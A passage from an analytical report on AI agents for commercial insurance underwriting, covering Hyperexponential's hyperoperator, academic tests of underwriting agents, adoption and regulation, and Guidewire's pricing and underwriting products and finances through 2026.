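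To find the mistake, the auditor has to compare the engine's inputs with the email. Hyperexponential offers a log called Decision Trace, which records each action, each use of a language model and each piece of data involved. That should show what the agent read and wrote down. This record matters more because Hyperexponential switches between models, so an insurer that runs the email again next year may be using a different model.

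### Four ways to use the agent, and what makes it stop

Wilson describes four modes. In straight-through execution, the agent moves a submission forward without waiting for anyone, sometimes all the way to a quote. His example is a renewal where little has changed and underwriters have already approved the standard price increase. This is a cautious place to start because a person has assessed the risk before and the insurer can compare the new data with last year's.

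In human review, the agent does the same preparation but pauses for an underwriter to decide. Insurers can mix the two within one case, for example by letting the agent handle clearance alone but requiring a person to approve the price.

Underwriters can also ask questions as they work. Wilson gives the example of asking what the insurer would have charged for the same risk six months ago. If Version 1 of the warehouse model was in force then, the answer is $33,333, compared with $27,451 now. He also gives the example of asking what happens if the deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays, changes. With a $100,000 deductible, a $1 million fire would cost the insurer $900,000, and the price would fall by 10% to $24,706. The language model only has to interpret the question and send the right figures to the engine.

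In the fourth mode, the agent constantly monitors the book for problems that no single submission would reveal, such as too many buildings in one place or prices drifting below the technical price. Suppose a team's warehouse prices slip from 100% of the technical price in January to 93% in June. Each discount may look reasonable, but together they raise the expected combined ratio from 95% to 99.5% and wipe out nearly all the profit. A manager alerted in June can act before the January renewals.

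Several things can make the agent stop and refer a risk. The submission may exceed someone's authority limit or need an exception to the appetite rules. The software may have too little confidence in what it read, or the insurer may require a person at that stage regardless. Hyperexponential's *Agentic AI for Insurance* adds limits on the premium and on the agent's operating budget, and says the checks take place before anything reaches the broker or commits the insurer. A simple version of such rules might look like this:

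```python
# Illustration only: not Hyperexponential's code
def next_step(contents, building_value, confidence, premium):
    if contents == "lithium batteries":
        return "decline"
    if confidence < 0.95:
        return "ask an underwriter to check the documents"
    if building_value > 5_000_000:
        return "refer to a senior underwriter"
    if premium < 10_000 or premium > 100_000:
        return "ask an underwriter to check the price"
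    return "send the quote"
```

The $12 million warehouse from earlier would go to a senior underwriter, and the furniture warehouse would get its quote. But the function declines risks before it checks confidence, so if the agent misreads "no lithium batteries" as "lithium batteries", the insurer will turn away a good client even when the software's confidence in its reading is low. Swapping the first two rules would fix that, but the function would still let a quote through if the agent misread the sprinklers with 99% confidence. Hyperexponential's launch material doesn't explain how the software measures its confidence, or how often its high-confidence readings are wrong.

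A sample screen from Hyperexponential shows what an underwriter might see in the morning. Three of the four submissions for cyber insurance (cover against losses from cyberattacks) have prices, ranging from £14,180 to £82,400, and the fourth is waiting for review. The time the agent saves will depend largely on how many submissions need review. An insurer with very strict limits would send almost everything to its underwriters. Loosening the limits would save more time, but the insurer would catch fewer mistakes.

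### The demonstration and the rollout

At the July conference, hyperoperator triaged and priced a broker's cyber insurance submission in under three minutes, with no manual data entry, according to Hyperexponential's launch notice. The full demonstration lasted 40 minutes. *hx Live London 2026* (Camps, 2026) reports that the agent first handled a straight-through risk and then a more complex one that needed an underwriter's review.

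Three minutes is much faster than the days or weeks that McKinsey describes for cases handled by hand, but much of those days or weeks is probably spent waiting for someone to open the email or reply to a question. The agent can eliminate the wait when it sends the quote itself. When a case needs review, the finished file still has to wait for an underwriter.

The demonstration is good evidence that the parts work together, at least on submissions that Hyperexponential chose, but weak evidence that the agent is accurate. The company didn't report whether an experienced underwriter, working separately, would have reached the same price, and one successful run doesn't show how often the agent would misread documents.

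In its July 8 launch notice, Hyperexponential promised a controlled rollout to customers "later this year". But by July 27, its *Book a Demo* described that rollout as under way and invited insurers to ask for a place in a later group. The first customers probably got access within three weeks of the launch.

The rollout of hyperoperator remained limited in late November. Camps's recap, still on the company's site on November 25, described it as open to "select customers". As of November 24, Hyperexponential's *The latest from hx* listed no general release. It listed an October conference in New York where the company promoted Workflow Builder, and newer posts on complex workflows and on seeing how a policy would affect the portfolio before selling it.

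### How much premium runs through the platform

Hyperexponential measures its reach by the premium that its customers handle on the platform each year. The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Annual premium | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over $22 billion | Hyperexponential, on Aviva's first 20 models |
| September 2025 | Over $45 billion | Hyperexponential, on Triage |
| December 2025 | Over $50 billion | Aviva, on its use of the AI tools |
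| March 2026 | Over $60 billion | Hyperexponential, on Banyan Risk |
| July 2026 | Over $75 billion | Hyperexponential, on hyperoperator |

In its launch notice for hyperoperator, Hyperexponential said the total had risen 66% in the past year, from $45 billion. The arithmetic is right, and the rise may have been even faster, since the company was still using the $45 billion figure in September 2025, less than ten months earlier. But companies often leave such figures unchanged for months, so the total may have passed $45 billion well before then, in which case the rise took longer.

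The company may also have changed what it counts. In February 2026, Hyperexponential's *hx for technology teams* listed $60 billion of premium "contracted" and more than $50 billion "processed". Contracted premium presumably includes business that customers have agreed to put on the platform but haven't moved yet. A month later, Hyperexponential said in the Banyan announcement that its customers were "processing" over $60 billion.

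If the $75 billion is contracted premium and the proportion processed stayed the same, the processed total in July was about $62.5 billion, which is 39% above $45 billion instead of 66%. That would still be rapid growth, but the company would not be close to the $100 billion a year that Santhirasenan said in his essay it was approaching. Even $75 billion would have to grow by a third to reach that figure.

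Hyperexponential earns what insurers pay for its software, and none of this premium is its revenue. When an insurer sells the warehouse policy for $33,333, the whole amount counts toward the premium total. A single large customer can also add billions of dollars of premium without increasing revenue proportionally.

Wilson cites the $75 billion of premium as proof of the platform underneath the AI agent hyperoperator, and it is reasonable evidence that insurers trust the calculation engines. But AI agents did not handle that premium. Hyperoperator had only just launched, so the total is almost no evidence of how well it works.

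In July 2026 Hyperexponential named Aviva, Allianz, Sompo, Beazley, Markel, HDI, Cincinnati, Convex and Bowhead among its customers. Some had only recently joined or expanded their use. Hyperexponential's *Our latest headlines and announcements* dates the news about Markel's Canadian business to May 2026 and the news about Allianz Commercial to June. A name on the list may refer to only one division of a larger group. At Aviva, for example, the early customer was the division for large and specialty clients, and the Cincinnati logo on the *Book a Demo* page belongs to Cincinnati Global Underwriting. These insurers use the platform, but Hyperexponential has not said which of them have hyperoperator.

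## What is known about results by late 2026

By late 2026 there was good evidence that underwriting software like Hyperexponential's saves time. A few experiments had measured how often AI agents reach the right decision, but there was very little evidence about profit. Software can save time without making decisions more accurate, and more accurate decisions may take years to increase profit.

### Hyperexponential's headline figures

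Hyperexponential's main claims for hx Renew are a combined ratio 3 to 6 percentage points lower, half the time from quote to bind, and rating models built ten times faster. Its leaflet on Guidewire's marketplace, an online catalogue of products that work with Guidewire's software, labels the 3 to 6 points a "targeted improvement" and names no insurer that has achieved it. The case studies from Aviva and Conduit Re measured speed and use, so they don't show whether the combined ratio improved.

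The leaflet presents the two speed figures as results but doesn't explain how Hyperexponential measured them or what it compared them with. It puts customers' annual premium at $37 billion, so it was probably written between 2023 and September 2025 and is not evidence about hyperoperator.

The leaflet first describes model building as ten times faster, which would be a 90% cut in time, and further down as "up to" ten times faster. Aviva and Antares each reported a 75% cut, which is four times faster. An insurer planning a budget should probably assume a speedup closer to four times.

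The claim about binding also changes further down, from half the time between quote and bind to "up to" half the time between submission and bind. Software can affect these two periods very differently. Suppose an underwriter takes six days to prepare a quote and the client takes four days to accept it. Software that cuts the preparation to one day halves the time from submission to bind, from ten days to five. The time from quote to bind is still four days because it depends on the client's decision.

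Other insurers have reported large time savings too. Zurich UK's underwriting workbench for commercial insurance cut processing times by 78% in less than two years, according to *Zurich cuts commercial underwriting time by 78% with AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The figure doesn't measure whether Zurich chose better risks.

### What 3 to 6 points would be worth

An insurer with $100 million of annual premium and a combined ratio of 95% makes an underwriting profit of $5 million a year. Each point cut from the ratio adds $1 million, so hitting Hyperexponential's target would raise the profit to between $8 million and $11 million, before the cost of the software.

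Saving time is unlikely to be enough to reach the target. If the insurer spent 5% of its premium on underwriters and their assistants, and the software let half as many people do the same work, the combined ratio would fall by only 2.5 points. The rest would have to come mainly from lower claims relative to premium, which means charging dangerous warehouses more or not insuring them.

That kind of improvement is hard to detect. With $100 million of premium, the insurer covers 3,000 warehouses at $33,333 each and expects 60 fires a year, each causing a $1 million loss. If the fires are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 7.7. Each fire adds one percentage point to the loss ratio, so chance alone often moves the ratio by more than the whole improvement Hyperexponential is aiming for.

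Now suppose better underwriting cuts the expected number of fires from 60 to 57. A common statistical rule is to take a difference seriously once it reaches twice its standard error. Even if the insurer knew its old average exactly, the number of years it would need is:

n = (2 × 7.7 / 3)² ≈ 26

The insurer would need between six and seven years to detect a 6-point improvement. An insurer ten times as large could detect the 3-point improvement in under three years. Both would take longer in practice because real losses vary in size and a single flood can hit many buildings at once. Liability insurers also have to wait for claims, which can arrive years after the policy ends.

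Market prices change in the meantime. Lisay (2026) reports in *Soft market will punish carriers whose AI strategy stopped at cost-cutting* that falling rates were squeezing insurers' margins in November 2026. If competition forces the insurer to cut every price by 5%, the same 60 fires produce a loss ratio of 63.2% instead of 60%, which cancels a 3-point improvement. Conversely, an insurer that installed the software just before prices rose would see its loss ratio improve even if the software did nothing.

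An insurer can learn something sooner by running a new rating model on old policies whose claims it already knows. If the warehouses rated riskiest did burn more often, for example, the model is useful for separating good risks from bad ones. The test is too easy if the actuary built the model using data from those same years. Hyperexponential's batch rating makes the test quick to run, but the result would mostly reflect the actuary's model, which might have done just as well in Excel.

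### An underwriting agent with a critic

Experiments with AI agents can produce results in weeks because they compare the agent's decisions with an answer key instead of waiting for claims. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tests whether a second agent can catch the first agent's mistakes.

The main agent read a submission, picked out the risks, checked the insurer's guidelines and recommended accepting, declining or referring the business. A critic agent then checked each stated fact against the documents and listed any problems. The main agent could revise its recommendation once before passing it to a human underwriter, who made the decision. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions.

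Roy and Singh used 500 cases from a dataset by Snorkel AI, a company that makes data for training and testing AI. Experienced underwriters had agreed on the correct decision for each case.

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
| Correct decisions, 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| Correct decisions, 250 medium cases | 93% | 97% |
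| Correct decisions, 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with invented facts or rules | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risks wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost of running the model, per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic helped most with complex cases. In one example, a restaurant stated on its application that it didn't serve alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent alone recommended the standard restaurant rate, but the critic spotted the contradiction. In a separate test of 30 cases with deliberately inconsistent facts, the agent alone flagged 13, while the agent and critic together flagged 27.

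The critic added 26 cents to the cost of each case, or $130 for all 500, and prevented 13 wrong acceptances, at $10 each. The greater burden was on underwriters' attention, because about one in eight of the critic's warnings was a false alarm.

Underwriters needed about two hours to handle a case by hand. With both agents, the whole process took about 30 minutes, including 5 to 10 minutes for the underwriter's review. Roy and Singh report 100% accuracy for the manual process, but only because they treated the experts' decisions as the correct answers. Any disagreement with the experts counted as an agent error, so the experiment could not have shown an agent doing better than people.

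The cases were also tidier than real submissions, and Roy and Singh call their results an upper bound on what an insurer should expect in daily use. They did not measure loss ratios. They also warn that underwriters may come to accept the agent's recommendations without really checking them. If that happened, human review would catch fewer of the remaining mistakes.

The dataset raises another doubt. It appears to belong to the same family as the benchmark that Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built at Snorkel AI and described in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026). That benchmark's applicants are fictional companies with short profiles that a language model wrote, and another language model plays the underwriter. Roy and Singh's examples include menus and inspection reports, which those profiles lack, and the paper doesn't explain where these documents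 came from.

Dsouza and colleagues tested 13 models on 300 tasks, such as deciding whether a company fits the insurer's appetite or which deductible to offer. The models got between 30% and about 90% of the answers right. For two of the best models, accuracy fell by roughly 20% when they had to get the same task right in all four attempts.

Models also did worse when the fictional insurer's rules differed from common practice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, got almost every answer right when the rules were unsurprising, but only 66% of them right when the rules were most surprising. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 92% to 88%. This problem seems smaller in better models. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 91%, according to Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite*.

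Roy and Singh's setup resembles hyperoperator's human review mode. Their results make it more plausible that an agent can prepare files for review quickly and mostly correctly. But their agent also applied the insurer's guidelines and calculated preliminary premiums itself. Hyperexponential's fixed code should prevent some of the mistakes this allows, but not a failure to notice that an application contradicts a menu.

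### Small-business applications without an underwriter

*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder use, in which the software decides alone unless it flags a case for help. The team, at Brigham Young University, worked with business owner policies, a standard package of cover for small firms.

Real underwriting files are confidential, so the team had a language model write a 143-page guidebook with rules for 127 types of business. It then created five applications for each type, or 635. Some met all the rules and some openly broke one. Others required a calculation, such as when a shop reports 14,000 square feet in one place and says elsewhere that groceries take up half of it, which is over the 5,000-square-foot limit for groceries. The rest left out an important fact, which the software could sometimes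 find in outside data. People checked the applications and the correct answers.

The team compared three systems. In the simplest, a single language model read the application with a fixed extract from the guidebook. A retrieval system searched the guidebook for relevant passages and gave those to the model. The agentic system split the work into steps. It checked the application against the rules, looked for missing facts in the guidebook or outside data, did any calculations, and then reviewed the decision. If it still lacked an important fact, it referred the case to a person.

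The table shows the share of correct decisions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, except in the last row, which uses the older and much cheaper GPT-4o mini.

| Type of application | Single model | Retrieval | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all the rules | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs a calculation | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact, available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
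| Missing fact, not available | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| All applications, GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 71.5% | 85.1% |

The agentic system's biggest advantage was in asking for help when it needed to. In the 127 cases where nobody could find the missing fact, the single model made an unsupported decision 55 times and the agentic system 20 times. The agentic system was slower, but still took only 4.7 seconds per application, compared with 1.6 for the single model.

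These results support Santhirasenan's view that the software around a language model matters more than the choice of model. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2 improved the agentic system by 1.4 points, while switching from a single model to the agentic system improved accuracy by 9 to 12 points. GPT-4o mini with the agentic software also beat GPT-5.2 on its own. But part of the agentic system's advantage came from extra information, because the single model couldn't look anything up in the outside data.

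An overall score of 86.5% is still too low for an insurer to let such a system decide everything alone. The most worrying result is that the agentic system made the wrong decision on 23 of the 127 applications that openly broke a rule. Richardson and colleagues don't report what it did with those 23. Referring them to an underwriter would waste a few minutes each, but accepting them would leave the insurer covering risks it had decided to refuse.

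The test may also have been easier than it looks. The correct answers were to accept 127 applications, reject 345 and refer 163, so a system that rejected every application would have scored 54%. The 127 applications that met all the rules seem to account for every acceptance. If so, the software never had to accept a business after doing a calculation or finding a missing fact, and a system that simply avoided accepting complicated applications would have scored well. This would also explain how the single model got 80% of the cases with a recoverable fact right without being able to recover it.

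Hyperexponential's calculation engines would always get the grocery sum right, but an agent would still have to find both numbers and detect when one is missing, the tasks on which the single model did worst. Hyperexponential's customers also insure much larger and more unusual risks than corner shops, with longer documents and rules that are harder to write down. But the nearly unchanged renewals that Wilson gives as an example of straight-through execution should be easier than new applications.

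Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Neither tested whether the price was right. Before letting hyperoperator send any quotes, an insurer could test it on several hundred old submissions and compare its extracted facts, referrals and prices with those of underwriters who hadn't seen its answers.

### How far insurers have adopted AI, and the rules they face

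Two-thirds of insurers and brokers in North America use AI in their core operations, but most don't consistently track what they earn from it. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reported these findings by the credit rating agency Moody's in October. Core operations include more than underwriting, so the share that uses AI to select or price commercial risks may be much lower. The lack of tracking helps explain why vendors have many figures for time saved but few for profit. An insurer can time an underwriter's work in an afternoon, but it can't measure returns without records of its results from before it installed the software.

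The consulting firm Accenture found that one in four insurers is expanding its use of AI to reinvent the business, but that a wide gap remains between experiments and company-wide use (Hughes, 2026, *One in four insurers are scaling AI to reinvent their business*). It also found that insurers were gaining revenue from AI. Accenture sells help with such projects, so the revenue finding deserves less trust than the one about the gap.

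Only 6% of insurers trust general-purpose AI for high-consequence decisions, according to Intelligent Insurer. That leaves room for specialized products like Hyperexponential's, but it isn't evidence that they work. Roy and Singh describe full automation of commercial underwriting decisions as rare, which fits with Hyperexponential's limited rollout of hyperoperator.

Supervisors allow insurers to use AI to price or decline commercial risks, but hold them responsible for the results. American states that have adopted the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin expect insurers to have a written program for governing AI, test for errors and unfair discrimination, and check the AI they buy from outside suppliers. The European Union's AI Act treats software that prices life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, but not software that prices fire insurance for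 a warehouse. For lower-risk uses, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, explained in an August 2025 opinion how existing insurance law applies. It expects insurers to keep records, be able to explain results and have people oversee the system, in proportion to the risk. Britain relies mainly on its general rules for insurers, including those on senior managers' accountability.

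## Guidewire's move toward pricing and underwriting, up to October 2026

Guidewire built its business on software for the work that follows an underwriter's decision to insure a risk. Its main product is InsuranceSuite, which Morningstar's *Guidewire Software Inc* divides into three systems. PolicyCenter handles policies from quote to renewal, BillingCenter handles payments and agents' commissions, and ClaimCenter manages claims. Guidewire also sells InsuranceNow, a package for midsized insurers.

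Guidewire's customers include State Farm, Zurich, AXA and Aviva. In the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in March, chief executive Mike Rosenbaum mentioned new deals with two insurers, one that writes more than $15 billion of premium a year and one that writes less than $50 million.

Guidewire charges insurers a percentage of the premium they manage on its software, not a fee per user. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2%, an insurer with $1 billion of premium would pay $2 million a year. If AI agents let the insurer halve its underwriting staff, that fee would stay the same, while a software company that charged per user could lose half its revenue from the insurer. Each contract also sets a premium baseline, and Guidewire can charge more once the insurer grows past it. Rising insurance prices therefore help Guidewire, and the falling prices of late 2026 would make these fee increases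 less common.

Guidewire used to license software that insurers ran on their own computers, but it now mostly sells subscriptions to software that it runs in the cloud. Cloud contracts made up 84% of ARR in July 2026, according to *Guidewire Software plunges* (2026), a Briefing.com analysis. That figure includes insurers that have agreed to move but haven't yet. In March Rosenbaum said only that more than half of customers had moved. The cloud makes it easier to sell add-ons because Guidewire updates its cloud software three times a year.

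### Why insurers rarely leave

An insurer's core system connects to hundreds of other systems and supplies the figures for its accounts and regulatory reports. Replacing it usually takes years. If the new system has incorrect records of which warehouses are covered, the insurer may not find out until it receives a claim for one of them.

Guidewire keeps more than 99% of its InsuranceSuite annual recurring revenue (ARR) each year, even after counting spending cuts by customers that stay. Chief financial officer Jeff Cooper reviewed five years of losses of more than $1 million of ARR each. Some customers had been in financial trouble or had stopped selling the type of insurance they used Guidewire for. One left because of an acquisition, and Guidewire ended another contract when it pulled out of Russia. Among these losses, Cooper found no customer that had chosen to replace Guidewire, unless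 a new owner effectively forced the change.

That record is impressive, but it partly reflects how difficult it is to leave. Even an insurer that was only moderately happy with PolicyCenter would probably stay.

The same difficulty slows Guidewire's own sales, since most new customers have to replace another core system. One Canadian insurer with about $8 billion of premium signed up for ClaimCenter in the quarter that ended in January 2026, after talks that began in 2008. Selling another product to an insurer that already uses PolicyCenter should be quicker, and pricing and underwriting were the obvious gaps in Guidewire's products.

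AI may weaken this protection. In March, an analyst asked Rosenbaum whether AI tools that translate old code would speed up the replacement of core systems. Rosenbaum expected AI to make these projects faster and cheaper, but said insurers would still have to rethink their products and procedures. Rosenbaum was talking about insurers moving to Guidewire, but if AI makes it much cheaper to move policies and rebuild connections, leaving Guidewire will also become cheaper.

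### Cyence, Akur8 and the partnership with Hyperexponential

Guidewire's first big purchase in this area came in October 2017, when it agreed to buy Cyence for about $275 million. Cyence analyzed risks for insurers and was best known for estimating losses from cyberattacks, for which insurers had few past claims to study. WSGR, the law firm that advised Cyence, put the payment at about $140 million in net cash plus about 1.6 million Guidewire shares. The sellers would get about 260,000 of those shares only if Cyence met operating and staff-retention targets. Guidewire's 2026 offer for Hyperexponential also included contingent consideration, of up to $400 million.

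Cyence's estimates could help underwriters judge cyber risks, but they didn't give Guidewire a general pricing business. More than eight years after Guidewire bought Cyence, Rosenbaum still described pricing as a market the company was starting to enter.

Hyperexponential joined Guidewire's partner program in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, which ran from May to July 2024. The two companies' products complemented each other because PolicyCenter could send hx Renew the facts about the furniture warehouse and get back the technical price of $27,451.

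The partnership was not exclusive. Guidewire's marketplace offers hundreds of applications, so Hyperexponential's listing there did not suggest that Guidewire planned to buy it. The two companies shared at least one important customer, Aviva, which prices large commercial risks on Hyperexponential's platform. By March 2026, Aviva's British business had agreed to move all its Guidewire software to the cloud.

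Guidewire also took a stake in Akur8, a French company whose software helps actuaries fit pricing models to past claims. Such software is most useful for car and home insurance. Insurers were already using Akur8, but the stake did not give Guidewire its own pricing product. Guidewire got one by buying Quantee, a Polish pricing software company, and relaunching its software as PricingCenter.

### PricingCenter

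Guidewire (2025) introduced PricingCenter on October 28, 2025, at its annual customer conference in Las Vegas. Actuaries use it to build a rating model, test how a change would affect prices and publish the new version in one program. Like hx Renew, it lets actuaries change a model without waiting for the IT department to reprogram it, but PricingCenter doesn't require them to write code.

PricingCenter can run simple tables and formulas, machine learning models, and algorithms that look for the most profitable price. It also supports generalized linear models, a standard tool of car and home insurers. In the common version of such a model, each fact about a risk multiplies the expected loss by some factor. With sprinklers as the only fact, it looks like this:

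expected loss = exp(a + b × sprinklers)

Here "sprinklers" is 1 if the building has them and 0 if it doesn't. The software looks for the values of a and b that best fit the insurer's past claims. Version 3 of the warehouse model has this form. For a $1 million fire, the expected loss without sprinklers, exp(a), is $23,529. Sprinklers reduce that loss by 30%, so exp(b) is 0.70.

In Version 3, the actuary simply decided on the 30%. Suppose the software has to estimate it from one year of claims on 3,000 warehouses, half of them with sprinklers. The insurer should see about 35 fires in the buildings without sprinklers and 25 in the others. The standard error of b is then roughly:

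√(1/35 + 1/25) ≈ 0.26

If the estimate is exactly 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 58% reduction in losses to a 17% increase, so the insurer can't be sure that sprinklers help. A car insurer measuring the effect of a safety feature might have 100 times as many claims. Its standard error would then be a tenth as large, and its interval would run from about a 26% reduction to a 34% reduction.

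Automatic model fitting suits car and home insurance, and to some extent small-business insurance, much better than unusual commercial risks. An underwriter of satellites can still use PricingCenter's tables and formulas, but the actuary has to supply most of the numbers. Guidewire did not present PricingCenter as being for particular kinds of insurance, but its president, John Mullen, acknowledged in March that making it fit every region and line of business would take a lot of work.

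At the launch, the technology chief of Bryte, a South African insurer, said pricing work that used to take months now took weeks. This comment, like Hyperexponential's case studies, is only about speed. Bryte had presumably been using the software before the relaunch, because Guidewire didn't close what it called its first PricingCenter deal until the following quarter.

### ProNavigator

On the day it introduced PricingCenter, Guidewire (2025) agreed to buy ProNavigator, whose software searches an insurer's manuals and procedures. An underwriter could ask whether a warehouse with lithium batteries needs a referral and get the insurer's rule without leaving the screen. ProNavigator works for personal and commercial insurance. It was already used by 34 insurance organizations in the United States and Canada, 12 of which were Guidewire customers.

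Finding the rule helps, but the underwriter still has to apply it and price the risk. Most of the early demand came from claims departments. Mullen said in March that there were conversations about underwriting but that sales were accelerating in claims.

Guidewire has reported these sales for the two products, each counted from its first full quarter with Guidewire:

| Quarter | PricingCenter deals | ProNavigator deals |
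|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1 | 9 |
| February to April 2026 | 3 | 5 |
| May to July 2026 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 12 | 28 |

The rise in the last quarter was partly seasonal, because Guidewire usually signs the most business just before its financial year ends. Still, PricingCenter was winning larger customers. According to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Guidewire Software Inc Earnings Call*, a transcript of the June call, the three spring deals were with insurers in Sweden and Poland and Oklahoma Farm Bureau, the first American buyer. That summer, Nationwide became the first American buyer from the industry's top tier, which one analyst put at about 90 insurers worldwide.

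Both products were on general sale by October 2026, but Cooper described PricingCenter as a large investment for a customer and expected sales to build slowly. Some buyers insist on a trial first, and all of them already have a way of setting prices that PricingCenter must replace.

ProNavigator sold faster because it cost less. An analyst on the March call recalled that Guidewire had expected about $4 million in ARR from it, and Cooper replied that sales were ahead of expectations. Even twice that would have been less than 1% of Guidewire's ARR.

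### UnderwritingCenter

UnderwritingCenter is the Guidewire product most similar to Hyperexponential's agents. According to its product page, it takes a commercial submission from the broker's documents and prepares it for quoting in PolicyCenter. An ingestion agent extracts the facts and adds online research and outside risk scores. A clearance agent checks the broker's license, searches the policy system for existing records and screens for sanctions. A triage agent compares the risk with the insurer's guidelines, and the underwriter receives a summary. Guidewire's earlier Olos release included an Underwriting Assistant for UnderwritingCenter.

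Guidewire calls this an "end-to-end underwriting application", but elsewhere on the page it says the available agents only help an underwriter decide whether a submission deserves a closer look. The underwriter still has to assess the risk, and PolicyCenter has to price it.

Guidewire aims the product at midsized, large and specialty commercial risks, but in November 2026 it also supported only three types of insurance, namely commercial vehicles, workers' compensation and one kind of general liability. The liability cover was for the excess and surplus market, which takes risks that ordinary American insurers turn down.

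UnderwritingCenter was not in general use either. Rosenbaum said in March that Guidewire was still developing it with a small group of customers and hoped to have a couple of them using it for real work within a few quarters. In November Guidewire was still looking for insurers to join its early access program, which lets selected customers try a product before its general release. Hyperoperator was also limited to selected customers at that point, but Hyperexponential had years of experience with its underlying pricing models. The overlap between UnderwritingCenter and Hyperexponential's products was therefore mostly in what Guidewire planned to build.

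### The Agentic Framework

Guidewire launched the Agentic Framework on August 3, 2026, as part of its Qusar release (Guidewire, 2026). Insurers can use it to build and run their own AI agents on Guidewire's cloud. They choose a language model for each task, and the framework gives the agent secure access to live policy, billing and claims data. The framework isn't tied to one kind of insurance, because it works with whatever is in the core system. UnderwritingCenter's agents also run on the framework.

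Access to live records is an advantage. An agent with access to PolicyCenter can check whether the insurer already covers the building next door, which it couldn't learn from the broker's email alone. But the core system mostly contains risks that the insurer accepted, while Hyperexponential's platform also has the rating models and the quotes that never became policies.

Guidewire advertised underwriting agents in its Qusar release, but the three agents it named did little underwriting. One summarized claims for claims handlers, and another took the first report of a loss by voice. Both were available only to a restricted group of customers. The third helped underwriters and customer service staff change existing policies, for example to add a second building, and was open only to early access customers.

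The release also included assistants for programmers, which Guidewire says work more than 40% faster than general coding assistants. The figure comes from Guidewire's tests on its own software, some of which is written in Gosu, a programming language Guidewire created. General assistants were probably trained on much less Gosu than Java or Python, so the result is plausible, but it is little evidence of how well Guidewire's agents would assess an insurance risk such as a warehouse.

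Rosenbaum did not expect Guidewire to supply all the AI its customers use. When he was asked in March whether the company wanted to own AI in insurance or just make it possible, he said it would own core systems. He expected smaller insurers to get more of their AI from Guidewire, and the largest to combine its products with those of other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced work with big insurers. Rosenbaum thought this would increase demand for Guidewire, because the AI companies' models are most useful when connected to a modern core system.

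That argument is reasonable for core systems but much weaker for a product like UnderwritingCenter. If Guidewire lets any company's agents connect to PolicyCenter, an insurer can keep PolicyCenter and buy underwriting agents from another company.

### Growth, guidance and a falling share price

Guidewire's shares fell 11.1% to $133.94 right after it reported results on June 4, 2026, according to StockStory's *Guidewire Software’s (NYSE:GWRE) Q1 CY2026* (2026). The drop cut Guidewire's market value by about $1.5 billion. Revenue had grown 27% and beaten analysts' forecasts, but annual recurring revenue (ARR), the better guide to future subscriptions, only matched them. StockStory attributed the drop to investors having hoped for more.

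Guidewire signed 11 cloud deals in the quarter, and Rosenbaum said the company had expected to close a couple more deals. With so few signed, two delayed deals could make a noticeable difference. Management blamed timing rather than a weak economy, according to MarketBeat's *Guidewire Software Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and raised its forecast for the year's revenue.

The shares had been falling long before June, when they were 39% below their September 3, 2025 price of $219.25 (Reuters, 2025). Investors had been worrying about AI's effect on software companies in general. Cooper said in March that Guidewire had published the extra figures on how rarely customers leave solely because of this worry. None of the sources shows how much of the fall came from that worry and how much from Guidewire's own results.

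On September 3, 2026, Guidewire (2026) reported that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) grew 19% in fiscal 2026, to $1.242 billion. Total revenue rose 23% to $1.475 billion, and operating income rose from $41 million to $150 million. Guidewire forecast ARR of $1.45 billion to $1.46 billion for fiscal 2027, which would be growth of about 18%.

The shares dropped again. Briefing.com attributed the drop to a weak first-quarter revenue forecast and the long wait before new contracts add much to ARR. The wait arises because fees in Guidewire's large deals start low and rise over the contract. If an insurer signs a five-year contract that starts at $2 million a year and rises to $5 million, ARR includes only the $2 million at first. Guidewire also publishes "fully ramped" ARR, which includes the full $5 million. That figure had grown 22%, to $1.578 billion, so customers had already agreed to fee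 increases worth about $336 million a year.

Guidewire's forecast for fiscal 2027 depended heavily on the later quarters. Adjusted for exchange rates, the company's ARR was $1.237 billion at the start of the year, so it needed to add about $218 million to reach the middle of its forecast range. It expected to add only about $19 million, or 9% of that, in the first three months. Briefing.com reported that contracts already signed covered more than half of the year's increase, so the forecast was less risky than the slow start suggests. The rest had to come from new sales, and a couple of late deals had already hurt the share price in June.

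Guidewire also spent $606 million buying back its own shares in fiscal 2026. It paid an average of $148.41 a share, about 11% above the price they fell to in June. Its cash and investments fell from $1.48 billion to $1.22 billion over the year, even though the business generated $390 million of cash.

With the September results, Rosenbaum said that AI was driving the company's momentum and that customers were adding its new pricing and AI products. The growth rates don't yet show any acceleration, since Guidewire had reported the same 19% growth in ARR and 22% in fully ramped ARR for fiscal 2025 in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Keeping up that pace requires more new business each year because the starting figure is larger. AI may have helped with that, but most of the new business still came from core systems. In March, Rosenbaum had attributed the improvement to larger core deals,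 not a shift toward new products.

Guidewire announced no acquisition in its September results release, and its forecast for fiscal 2027 covered only the business it already had. It agreed to buy Hyperexponential less than eight weeks later.

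## October 2026: Guidewire's reasons for buying, and the doubts

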